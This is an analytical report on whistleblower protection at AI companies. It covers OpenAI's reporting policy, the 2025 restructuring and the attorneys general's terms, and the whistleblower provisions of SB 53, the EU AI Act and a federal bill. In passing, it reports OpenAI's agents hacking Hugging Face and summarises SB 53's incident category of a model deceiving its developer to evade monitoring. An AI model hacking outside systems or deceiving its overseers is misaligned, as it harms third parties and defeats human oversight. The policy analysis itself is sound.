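An employee can report misconduct to a manager, the human resources, legal or compliance teams, the security investigators, or the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. An investigator then collects documents, interviews the people involved and decides whether anyone broke a law or policy. OpenAI promises an update within 30 days in most cases, and may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing some cases, including those about retaliation. It may also inform the board's audit committee of serious allegations.

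OpenAI prefers staff to discuss AI safety concerns in their ordinary work, but staff can also take concerns to the compliance team or the Integrity Line. The compliance team reviews each concern with subject experts. It may decide that the right people have already made the decision with enough information, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it.

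A tester who thinks a model is too dangerous to release might therefore learn only that the appropriate executives have considered the matter. The policy would entitle the same tester to more if someone had intentionally broken a safety rule, because that counts as misconduct. But the policy also lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules on severe risks, as an AI safety concern. The process may depend on whether the breach was intentional, which the tester may have no way of knowing.

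OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith, meaning with a reasonable belief, even without proof. Its definition of retaliation includes subtle measures such as isolating a colleague, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employee who gets a poor review after reporting a danger would have to show that the report was the reason.

Staff may also report to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first. The policy names the SEC, Congress and the California attorney general, including for reports under SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. It does not give staff the same freedom to speak to journalists. It lists leaks to the media and the use of unapproved communication channels among the misconduct that OpenAI asks staff to report. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*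 (Nolan, 2026) argued that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

In a post announcing its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and defended the restriction by citing the importance of its technology for US national security. Current and former employees may reveal trade secrets only in a protected disclosure, so OpenAI has not accepted the letter's principle that staff may publish confidential information once other processes have failed. The policy's European appendix recognises a narrower right, because EU law can protect a public disclosure when, for example, the authorities have not acted in time or the danger is imminent.

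### What the other companies have published

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some exit agreements, as Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged in July 2024. He said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, included a similar promise in the version that took effect in October 2024. Anthropic's promises covered safety concerns, while OpenAI's release covered criticism of any kind.

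The table combines a late 2025 survey of companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, with assessments by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies.

| Company | Published whistleblowing policy | Other public information |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since October 2024 | Anonymous hotline |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of the RSP | Three channels for safety concerns, with confidentiality |
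| Google DeepMind | No | Google's code of conduct lists channels and bans retaliation |
| Meta | No | Code of conduct describes channels and investigations and refers to a policy the public cannot retrieve |
| xAI | No | Says staff can tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety |

Companies marked "No" in the second column may still have internal channels for staff concerns. Google DeepMind and xAI described their internal policies in the survey, and Meta's code of conduct lists where employees can take concerns. A June 2026 version of the tracker in AIWI's *AI Companies* still listed only OpenAI as having a public policy, probably because Anthropic's covers only one kind of violation. None of the companies published figures on how many reports staff had made or what had happened to those who made them.

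Meta's treatment of a former executive suggests why contracts matter more than codes of conduct. After Sarah Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, a critical memoir of her years at Facebook, the company used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, she later appeared on stage in London and gestured to her fellow speaker to answer whenever the conversation came close to the subject of Facebook.

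### AIWI's criticisms and the companies' answers

AIWI had sent OpenAI's leaders a detailed critique of the 2024 policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations at least in part. AIWI approved of the separate category for AI safety concerns and the larger role for the compliance team. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before it received the critique, so the critique may not have led to the improvements.

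AIWI's main remaining objection concerns independence. The policy does not explain how independent the compliance team is of the legal department and the executives, and it gives employees who disagree with the outcome no way to appeal to the board. OpenAI also does not rule out claiming legal privilege over discussions of a report. If an employee sued for retaliation, the company could try to keep those discussions out of court, much as Meta could with research that its lawyers had supervised.

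Only the policy's European appendix commits OpenAI to asking for consent before sharing information that could identify someone. The policy also omits several measures that SB 53 requires, including monthly progress updates to the person who reported. AIWI accepts that OpenAI may take these measures without writing them into the policy, but employees deciding whether to report cannot count on that.

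Some of AIWI's evidence is weaker. AIWI suggests that reporting inside a company may raise the risk of retaliation, citing research that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most employees try their own company first. If 95 of every 100 people who report do so internally, they would make up about 95 per cent of retaliation cases even if internal and external reporting were equally risky.

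AIWI's interviews with AI staff suggest why a channel might go unused. Many interviewees did not know about or understand their employer's system, and one expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. According to one former insider, managers were automatically told which employees had taken training on whistleblowing. The interviews cannot establish how common these problems are, but a company could show how common they are among its own staff by publishing the results of an anonymous survey.

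Most companies have not answered publicly. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not reply when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies. One AI company, which AIWI would not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. Protecting trade secrets, the usual reason for secrecy, is a poor reason to hide a reporting procedure, because rivals gain nothing from knowing which team at Meta receives complaints or how soon it must reply.

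### What former and current staff can rely on

The May 2024 release changed existing contracts. Under California's Civil Code, a written release ends an obligation even if the person released gives nothing in return. If California law governs the agreement, a former employee who has OpenAI's email can show it to a judge, and OpenAI cannot reinstate the ban. Someone who never received the email has weaker protection, because they would have to rely on Altman's public statements and might need to prove that those statements led them to speak out.

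Anyone whose non-disparagement clause was mutual also remains bound by it. The release left in place the secrecy agreements that staff signed when they joined, so it does not allow anyone to publish confidential information. Kokotajlo was bound by his secrecy agreement even though he never signed the exit agreement.

The Raising Concerns Policy gives current staff much less. AIWI notes that an internal policy usually creates enforceable rights only if the company says so and does not disclaim them in the employment contract. Even a binding policy may not last. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the Supreme Court of California held that a telephone company could end a job-security policy it had promised to its managers. An employer may do this after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, and without taking away benefits that employees have already earned.

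OpenAI expanded its policy from three pages to thirteen without needing anyone's agreement, and could shorten it the same way. OpenAI cannot remove rights that the policy repeats from statutes, such as the right to report to the SEC. Its promise to review concerns about dangers that break no law is largely voluntary.

The release also does nothing for future employees. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so another frontier developer could still offer its staff a similarly broad agreement. They therefore favour a federal bill that would prevent any company from enforcing a contract term in which employees waive the bill's whistleblower protections.

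## Former employees and OpenAI's restructuring, 2025

In May 2024 OpenAI freed most former staff to criticise the company, but this gave them no power over its decisions. In April 2025 two overlapping groups of former employees tried to stop OpenAI from ending non-profit control of its business. One group made a submission to a federal judge, who refused to accept it. The other joined academics and campaigners in writing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who already had authority over OpenAI because it was a charity. Six months later, the attorneys general obtained written safety terms from the company.

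### A business under a charity's control

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit whose legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donations did not cover the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors' returns were capped, and any profit above the cap belonged to the non-profit.

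Formally, OpenAI's board could put the mission first even if investors earned nothing. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he returned within days. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. The non-profit would no longer control the business, but would own shares in the new company and pay for work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that its unusual structure made it harder to raise money and hire staff. Some investors had insisted on getting their money back with interest if OpenAI did not simplify its finances, according to a court filing quoted in Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025).

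### Who can sue on behalf of humanity?

A charity has no shareholders to object when its directors misuse its assets, and its beneficiaries may be too numerous to organise. US states therefore make the attorney general responsible for objecting. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, represented them because OpenAI was a Delaware corporation. Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, had authority because OpenAI did business and held charitable assets there.

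Either of them could ask a court to block a transaction that threatened the charity's purpose. Pennsylvania's attorney general did this in 2002, when a charitable trust planned to sell its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey. The courts halted the sale.

Ordinary OpenAI employees could sue over their own pay or dismissal, but not to enforce the charitable duties that the directors owed to the public. California lets a private person sue in the state's name as a "relator", but only with the attorney general's permission. Musk applied and Attorney General Rob Bonta refused, as OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) records. Musk could still sue in his own name because he had donated to OpenAI. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) puts his early gifts at $38 million. He claimed that OpenAI had accepted the money for charitable purposes and then betrayed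 those purposes.

### The former employees' brief

A friend-of-the-court brief lets someone outside a lawsuit offer information or arguments that may help the judge, as The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* explains. The people who file it do not become parties, so they cannot demand documents, question witnesses or appeal. In a federal trial court, they usually need the judge's permission to file.

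On 11 April 2025 Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, asked for that permission in Musk's case on behalf of twelve former OpenAI employees. Most had worked on safety or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). The twelve included Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders, who had also signed the "right to warn" letter.

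The twelve said the non-profit structure was a key reason they and many colleagues had joined, according to Neowin's *Former OpenAI employees back Elon Musk's lawsuit over company restructure*. They said that at a staff meeting in late 2020, Altman had called the non-profit's oversight paramount. In passages quoted by NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*, they argued that giving up control would "fundamentally violate" the mission and breach the trust of employees and donors.

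This was evidence that OpenAI's leaders had presented non-profit control to staff as a serious commitment. It could not show what they had promised Musk, who left in 2018, and the twelve former employees were not suing over promises made to them.

Todor Markov, one of the twelve, added a three-page declaration. He accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements, and inferred that Altman was probably insincere about OpenAI's Charter too. The Charter is a public statement of principles, including a promise to avoid a dangerous race to build AGI. Markov wrote that it had served as "a smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff. Even if Altman did lie about the exit agreements, that is weak evidence of how he viewed the Charter. Markov's interests were mixed, since he worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI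 equity, which could lose value if Musk won.

OpenAI replied that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It pointed out that Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked, was also a public benefit corporation. But the twelve had objected that the non-profit would lose control, which could happen even if it continued to exist.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief in a footnote, writing that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues before her. She was deciding whether to dismiss parts of Musk's case, and because courts generally take the plaintiff's facts as true at that stage, further testimony was of little use. She had accepted an earlier brief from the advocacy group Encode, when Musk was asking her to halt the restructuring while the case went on. Encode (2024) had argued that halting it would serve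 the public interest, which she had to consider in ruling on that request.

### The letter to the attorneys general

Less than two weeks after Lessig's filing, the coalition Not for Private Gain published its letter to Bonta and Jennings. Ten signatories listed past employment at OpenAI, and five of them had also joined the brief. Other signatories included Lessig, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and Arturo Béjar, later a witness against Meta.

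The letter relied mainly on OpenAI's public record, so its argument did not depend on former employees' recollections. The articles of incorporation set out OpenAI's legal purpose. In 2019 OpenAI had announced that investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter ahead of their financial stakes. In May 2023 Altman had told the Senate that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and had listed non-profit control, capped profits and an independent board among its safeguards. The signatories asked what had changed since then to make those safeguards obstacles.

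They also argued that no price could compensate the non-profit for losing control. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

OpenAI could answer that a charity without enough money to compete would have no influence on AGI, and that humanity would be worse off if a less careful company built it first. The signatories replied that OpenAI's own record, including the exit agreements and reports of rushed safety tests, gave little reason to trust it more than its competitors. That reply also counts against the old structure, because the exit agreements and the reported rushing happened under non-profit control. The signatories acknowledged this difficulty in a footnote and argued that officials should enforce a neglected duty rather than abolish it.

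### The October 2025 terms

OpenAI abandoned the original plan in May 2025 and said the non-profit would stay in control of the new public benefit corporation. Negotiations over the details took almost six months. OpenAI and Bonta's office agreed on the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October, and Jennings announced similar commitments the next day. In return, neither official objected to the restructuring. The table gives the main safety terms of the California agreement.

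| Term | Who can enforce it, and how |
|---|---|
| The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions on safety and security | The non-profit can remove directors. The attorney general can sue under the agreement |
| The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it | The non-profit, through a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval. The attorney general receives the contract and advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority |
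| The committee belongs to the non-profit. Its chair may not be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings | The attorney general can sue |
| OpenAI will continue measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others | The attorney general can sue, but the agreement specifies no measures |
| The non-profit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in control of the company, its mission or the right to appoint its directors | The attorney general can hire experts at the non-profit's expense to review major transactions, and can go to court |
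| Within a year, a second director must serve only on the non-profit's board. The company must also publish yearly reports on its mission | The attorney general can sue |

Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. That makes its terms binding, unlike those of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. The agreement sets no fines, so the attorney general would have to persuade a judge to order compliance. Bonta made his consent conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him. Jennings likewise reserved the right to go to court.

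The rule on directors is the most ambitious term and probably the hardest to enforce. Bonta could easily show a breach if OpenAI deleted the rule from the company's certificate of incorporation, but it would be much harder to prove that directors had thought about profit when they approved a particular model. The directors could say that an early release served the mission by keeping OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security" decisions, so it is unclear whether the rule covers, for example, a choice to shorten testing to meet a launch date.

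Bonta and Jennings also had more leverage before the deal than after it. They consented in exchange for promises, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept Millstone's reactors shut until the company had shown that its programmes worked. A court would be reluctant to undo the restructuring after investors had received their shares.

No term of the agreement gives employees a right to take a warning to the committee or the attorney general, or protects them if they do. Employees are not parties to the agreement, so they probably could not sue to enforce it. But it may help them indirectly, because a researcher who believes that directors let profit decide a safety question can now report a possible breach of a charity's legal duties. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code would arguably protect such a report to Bonta's office, even if no law specifically prohibited releasing the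 model.

### What the signatories obtained

| Request in April 2025 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The non-profit keeps control | Granted, though its board may later give up the special shares that carry control |
| The mission comes before profit in every decision | Granted only for safety and security |
| The attorneys general, directors and others with a special interest can enforce the duty to the mission | The attorneys general can. The agreement gives no such right to outsiders |
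| Investors' profits stay capped | Refused. The non-profit received shares instead |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and to help it | The company must publish the Charter, which contains the promise |
| The non-profit owns any AGI | Not included. The non-profit gets access to the company's research and models |
| The board has the staff and budget to oversee the company | The company must supply reasonable resources without charge |

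The non-profit's stake was about 26 per cent, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). That made it one of the richest charities in the world, but it would no longer receive all profits above a cap. The signatories had argued that control mattered more than money, and they got much of what they wanted on control.

The terms also changed less than they appear to. The committee already had its powers under a resolution that the non-profit's board passed in September 2024, before the former employees wrote to anyone. The agreement preserved these powers and made it harder for OpenAI to reduce them unnoticed.

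### Why OpenAI changed its plan

OpenAI dropped the original plan within a month of the brief and the letter, but the officials had become involved much earlier. Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the restructuring, and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. Her office says that OpenAI changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. It has reason to claim credit, but OpenAI also cited its discussions with the two officials, along with conversations with civic leaders. Of the plan's critics, only Jennings and Bonta could themselves have brought a case on the public's behalf.

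Civic groups had also pressed for action. By July 2024, the consumer group Public Citizen had called for an investigation in *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation*. More than 50 Californian labour and non-profit organisations asked Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. In a letter to Bonta on 15 May, OpenAI (2025) denied breaching any charitable trust and said its critics' arguments echoed those of competitors who would gain from its downfall. The newsletter Obsolete, which obtained the letter, noted that the attorneys general could still block the revised plan.

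Musk's lawsuit put financial and public pressure on OpenAI, but less legal pressure than the suit's size suggests. In March 2025, the judge refused to halt the restructuring while the case continued. The suit may have mattered more as a forum for disclosure. Mealey's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* reports that Jennings disclosed her investigation in a brief she filed in the case.

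At least one term, the commitment on teenagers, reflects the officials' own priorities. Not for Private Gain's letter had not mentioned teenagers. In September 2025, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board about chatbots' interactions with children and reports linking those interactions to suicides, according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) reported that Bonta said OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that the two officials' offices would enforce this. The commitment followed the next month.

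The former employees most plausibly influenced the priority given to safety. They could say from experience that OpenAI had recruited people with promises of non-profit control, and their letter gave the attorneys general a detailed legal case for keeping it. But neither attorney general has said how much the letter influenced them, and charity lawyers could have found the same articles of incorporation without it. Without the former employees, the attorneys general would probably still have demanded that the non-profit stay in control. It is harder to say whether they would have insisted that directors ignore profit in safety decisions.

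### The verdict and the first year of the terms

Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct with a hasty deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Musk asked the court to unwind the restructuring, remove Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its non-profit. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found after about 90 minutes that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. Musk said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the agreements with the two states stayed in place.

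Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified at the trial that the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases and had caused others by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. When the deal was announced, a critic named Weissman had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that non-profit control was "illusory" because the non-profit had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is evidence against that view, but the committee already had its powers before the October terms, so the two delays may predate them.

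In September 2026 the campaigners behind the letter checked whether OpenAI had complied with each term (Not for Private Gain, *Update*, 2026). They found no sign that the non-profit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chaired both boards, had testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization". About a month before the deadlines, OpenAI had not named the second separate director or published its first annual report.

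The campaigners rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule on directors, mainly because its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face that July. The hack suggests poor safety decisions, but it doesn't show that directors considered profit when making them. Board minutes would be better evidence, and the attorneys general can more easily ask for them than the public can, because OpenAI's senior staff must meet with Bonta's office every quarter.

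Neither attorney general is publicly known to have gone to court to enforce the October terms. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI alleged a public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

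## The laws that protect people who report AI risks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who take a warning to the state's attorney general. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it four weeks before OpenAI reached an agreement with California in October 2025. That agreement gave OpenAI's employees no right to take a warning to the attorney general.

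Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a US Senate bill, would cover AI workers in every state, but Congress has not passed it. That bill and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) set out the American terms, and *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises several of the European ones.

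| | SB 53 | Article 87 and the EU directive | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees only for breaches of law | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and directors. Also colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
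| Subjects | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI. Failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| Recipients | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | The company's reporting channel, the EU AI Office or a national authority. The public in limited cases | A regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act |
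| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable grounds to think the information true | Reasonable belief |
| Proof of retaliation | The employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway | The worker shows a report and a later harm. The employer must prove that it had other grounds | As in California |
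| Remedies | Court orders, legal fees and other remedies under state law | Interim relief and full compensation, under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages, legal fees |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force for AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 | Pending on 5 November 2026 |

### Who may report a danger under SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. Anthropic's revenue rose 1,300 per cent to $16.3 billion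 in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so its revenue in the same months of 2025 must have been about $1.2 billion. Anthropic therefore passes the revenue test, and the extra duties apply to it if it also meets the computing threshold.

Within these companies, the protection for reporting a danger belongs to a *covered employee*, someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of incident:

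- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) without permission, and this causes death, injury or property loss.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

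Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* called the law's definition of a whistleblower unprecedented. The definition could cover everyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights, or only the team that deals with catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI expects that a court may have to decide which reading applies, and employees have to choose whether to speak up before any ruling.

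One provision that could reduce the uncertainty requires a developer to tell covered employees about their rights, either with a notice posted in the workplace or with an annual written notice that each of them acknowledges. The written notice is good evidence that the company regarded its recipient as covered, and much stronger evidence than a posted one.

Contractors have no protection under the Act, although AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses or to run safety tests. Earlier drafts of the bill appear to have included them. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, could not recall key details of its last-minute changes when the San Francisco Public Press asked him about them for *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

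A covered employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees. A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. In deciding whether to do so, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten colleagues into silence, and the order stays in force during an appeal. This early protection matters because cases can take years. John Barnett's case against Boeing was still open after seven.

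### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

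The conditions exclude some very large harms. If a criminal gang directs a model to attack hospitals, the cyberattack does not qualify, however many patients die, because it has human oversight. A chatbot that contributed to hundreds of suicides would probably fall outside the definition too, because each death would be a separate incident and the casualty threshold is more than 50 per incident.

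Nobody can calculate the casualties from an untested model that precisely. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, and so does not lose protection by honestly overestimating it. But the Institute for Law & AI worries that people will stay silent because they cannot tell whether their concern is big enough. It contrasts the threshold with New York's general whistleblower law, which can cover a danger to one person.

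### When a company breaks its own safety policy

Any employee may report a company that has broken a rule under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, so the definition of catastrophic risk matters less in those cases. SB 53 created several such rules. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.

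This closes part of the gap that the state's expert report described in 2025, when a developer could ignore its published safety policy without breaking any law. If a large developer releases a model without a promised test, a tester who learns of it can now report a legal violation without having to show that the model is dangerous.

The company still writes the framework and can remove a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes a voluntary commitment binding only while it stays in the framework, and a cautious legal department has a reason to promise less.

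### Reports inside the company

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously to the company. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. The system therefore has to let the company reply without knowing who the employee is, for example through an inbox that the employee opens with a code instead of a name.

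SB 53 also requires the company to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director whom the report accuses, so a manager can no longer keep a warning from the board. At Boeing, Ed Pierson had to write to the directors himself after he retired. But SB 53 does not require the directors to reply or change anything, and they can still approve the release after receiving a warning.

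The Institute for Law & AI points out two weaknesses in the channel. SB 53 requires it to be "reasonable" without defining the term, so a company could put its own lawyers in charge. An employee also needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Nothing expressly forbids the company from trying to identify who made a report, so an employee with an honest suspicion but not reasonable cause could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them.

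### What the attorney general can do

From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual report on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The report will go to the Legislature and the governor and will contain only combined, anonymous information. None of the leading AI companies publishes figures on its staff's reports, so even a total would be new information. But the total will omit warnings that stayed inside the company, and a low total could mean that employees were content, afraid or unsure whether the law covered them.

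The attorney general can sue for a civil penalty if an employee's report shows a breach of SB 53. If the report shows a grave danger without a breach, the law still protects the employee but gives the attorney general no clear power to act. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from AI companies, also has no clear power to make those companies change their conduct.

### The $1 million penalty

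A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, hides an incident, makes a forbidden false statement or departs from its framework. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million for catastrophic incidents, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The civil penalty does not cover retaliation, so the state's penalty for punishing a whistleblower remains the $10,000 in the general law, although the employee can also sue for damages.

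In the earlier model, a company ignores a warning when p × q × L < C. Suppose L is only the $1 million penalty and C is the same $20 million fix. Even if exposure and enforcement are certain (p = q = 1), the company saves $19 million by ignoring the warning. If p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the state would have to prove 134 separate violations before the fix became cheaper. With a $10 million penalty, it would have had to prove 14.

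The $1 million penalty, about what Anthropic took in every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, also barely matters when added to a larger loss. If the company already stood to lose $500 million in lawsuits and lost business, the penalty would lower the value of p × q at which it pays for the fix from 0.04 to 0.0399.

SB 53 is more likely to change a company's decision by raising p and q. Protecting employees raises p because it makes exposure more likely, and a written duty raises q because it gives an official something to enforce. In an example with invented figures, if p rose from 0.05 to 0.2 and q from 0.2 to 0.25, the expected loss on $501 million would rise from about $5 million to about $25 million, and the company would pay for the fix. Most of that $501 million comes from customers and courts, however. If a danger would cost the company little beyond the fine, SB 53 gives it almost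 no reason to act, assuming it cares only about minimising costs.

### The EU tool and 2 August 2026

The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool to Report AI Act Breaches*. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says that anyone with a professional connection to a provider the office supervises can use it. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. The office can ask them questions and send updates through a secure inbox without learning who they are. A separate complaint tool is open to any person or organisation, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*.

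For the first eight months, the tool's main safeguard was confidentiality. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission warned that the directive's ban on retaliation would not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026. Before then, a worker whose employer identified them could rely on the directive only if their report also concerned a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy. The directive now covers breaches of the AI Act on their own. Workers who make a report should receive feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

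On the same day, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. A report to the AI Office can therefore reach a regulator that has a rule to apply and the power to stop sales, the combination that gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its leverage at Millstone.

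At Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, 3 per cent of a year's turnover would be about $980 million. If p × q is 0.04, the expected loss is $39 million, enough to justify the $20 million fix. If the regulator hears about breaches or acts on them so rarely that p × q is 0.01, the expected loss is $9.8 million, and the company would still ignore the warning despite the large maximum fine.

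The directive works through national law and, as Kodama and Chen note, protects employees whose contracts fall under EU law. A researcher in San Francisco can write to the AI Office but would probably have to rely on American law if dismissed. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI may help a little. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, which includes a promise not to retaliate against anyone who tells the authorities about systemic risks they learned of through work for the company. The promise covers reports of dangers as well as breaches and is not limited to workers in Europe. But a worker probably could not sue on it and would need the Commission to act.

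### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced S. 1792 in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would cover almost any employer that pays someone to work, including small companies as well as OpenAI. It would protect reports about a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger", with no minimum number of casualties. Because of the word "failure", a tester who goes to a regulator on the day they discover a danger might have to show reasonable grounds to think the company had already responded badly.

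The bill would also void any contract that waives its protections, including an agreement to settle disputes in private arbitration first. Under the bill, a contract like OpenAI's old exit agreement could not stop a former employee from reporting such a danger to the government.

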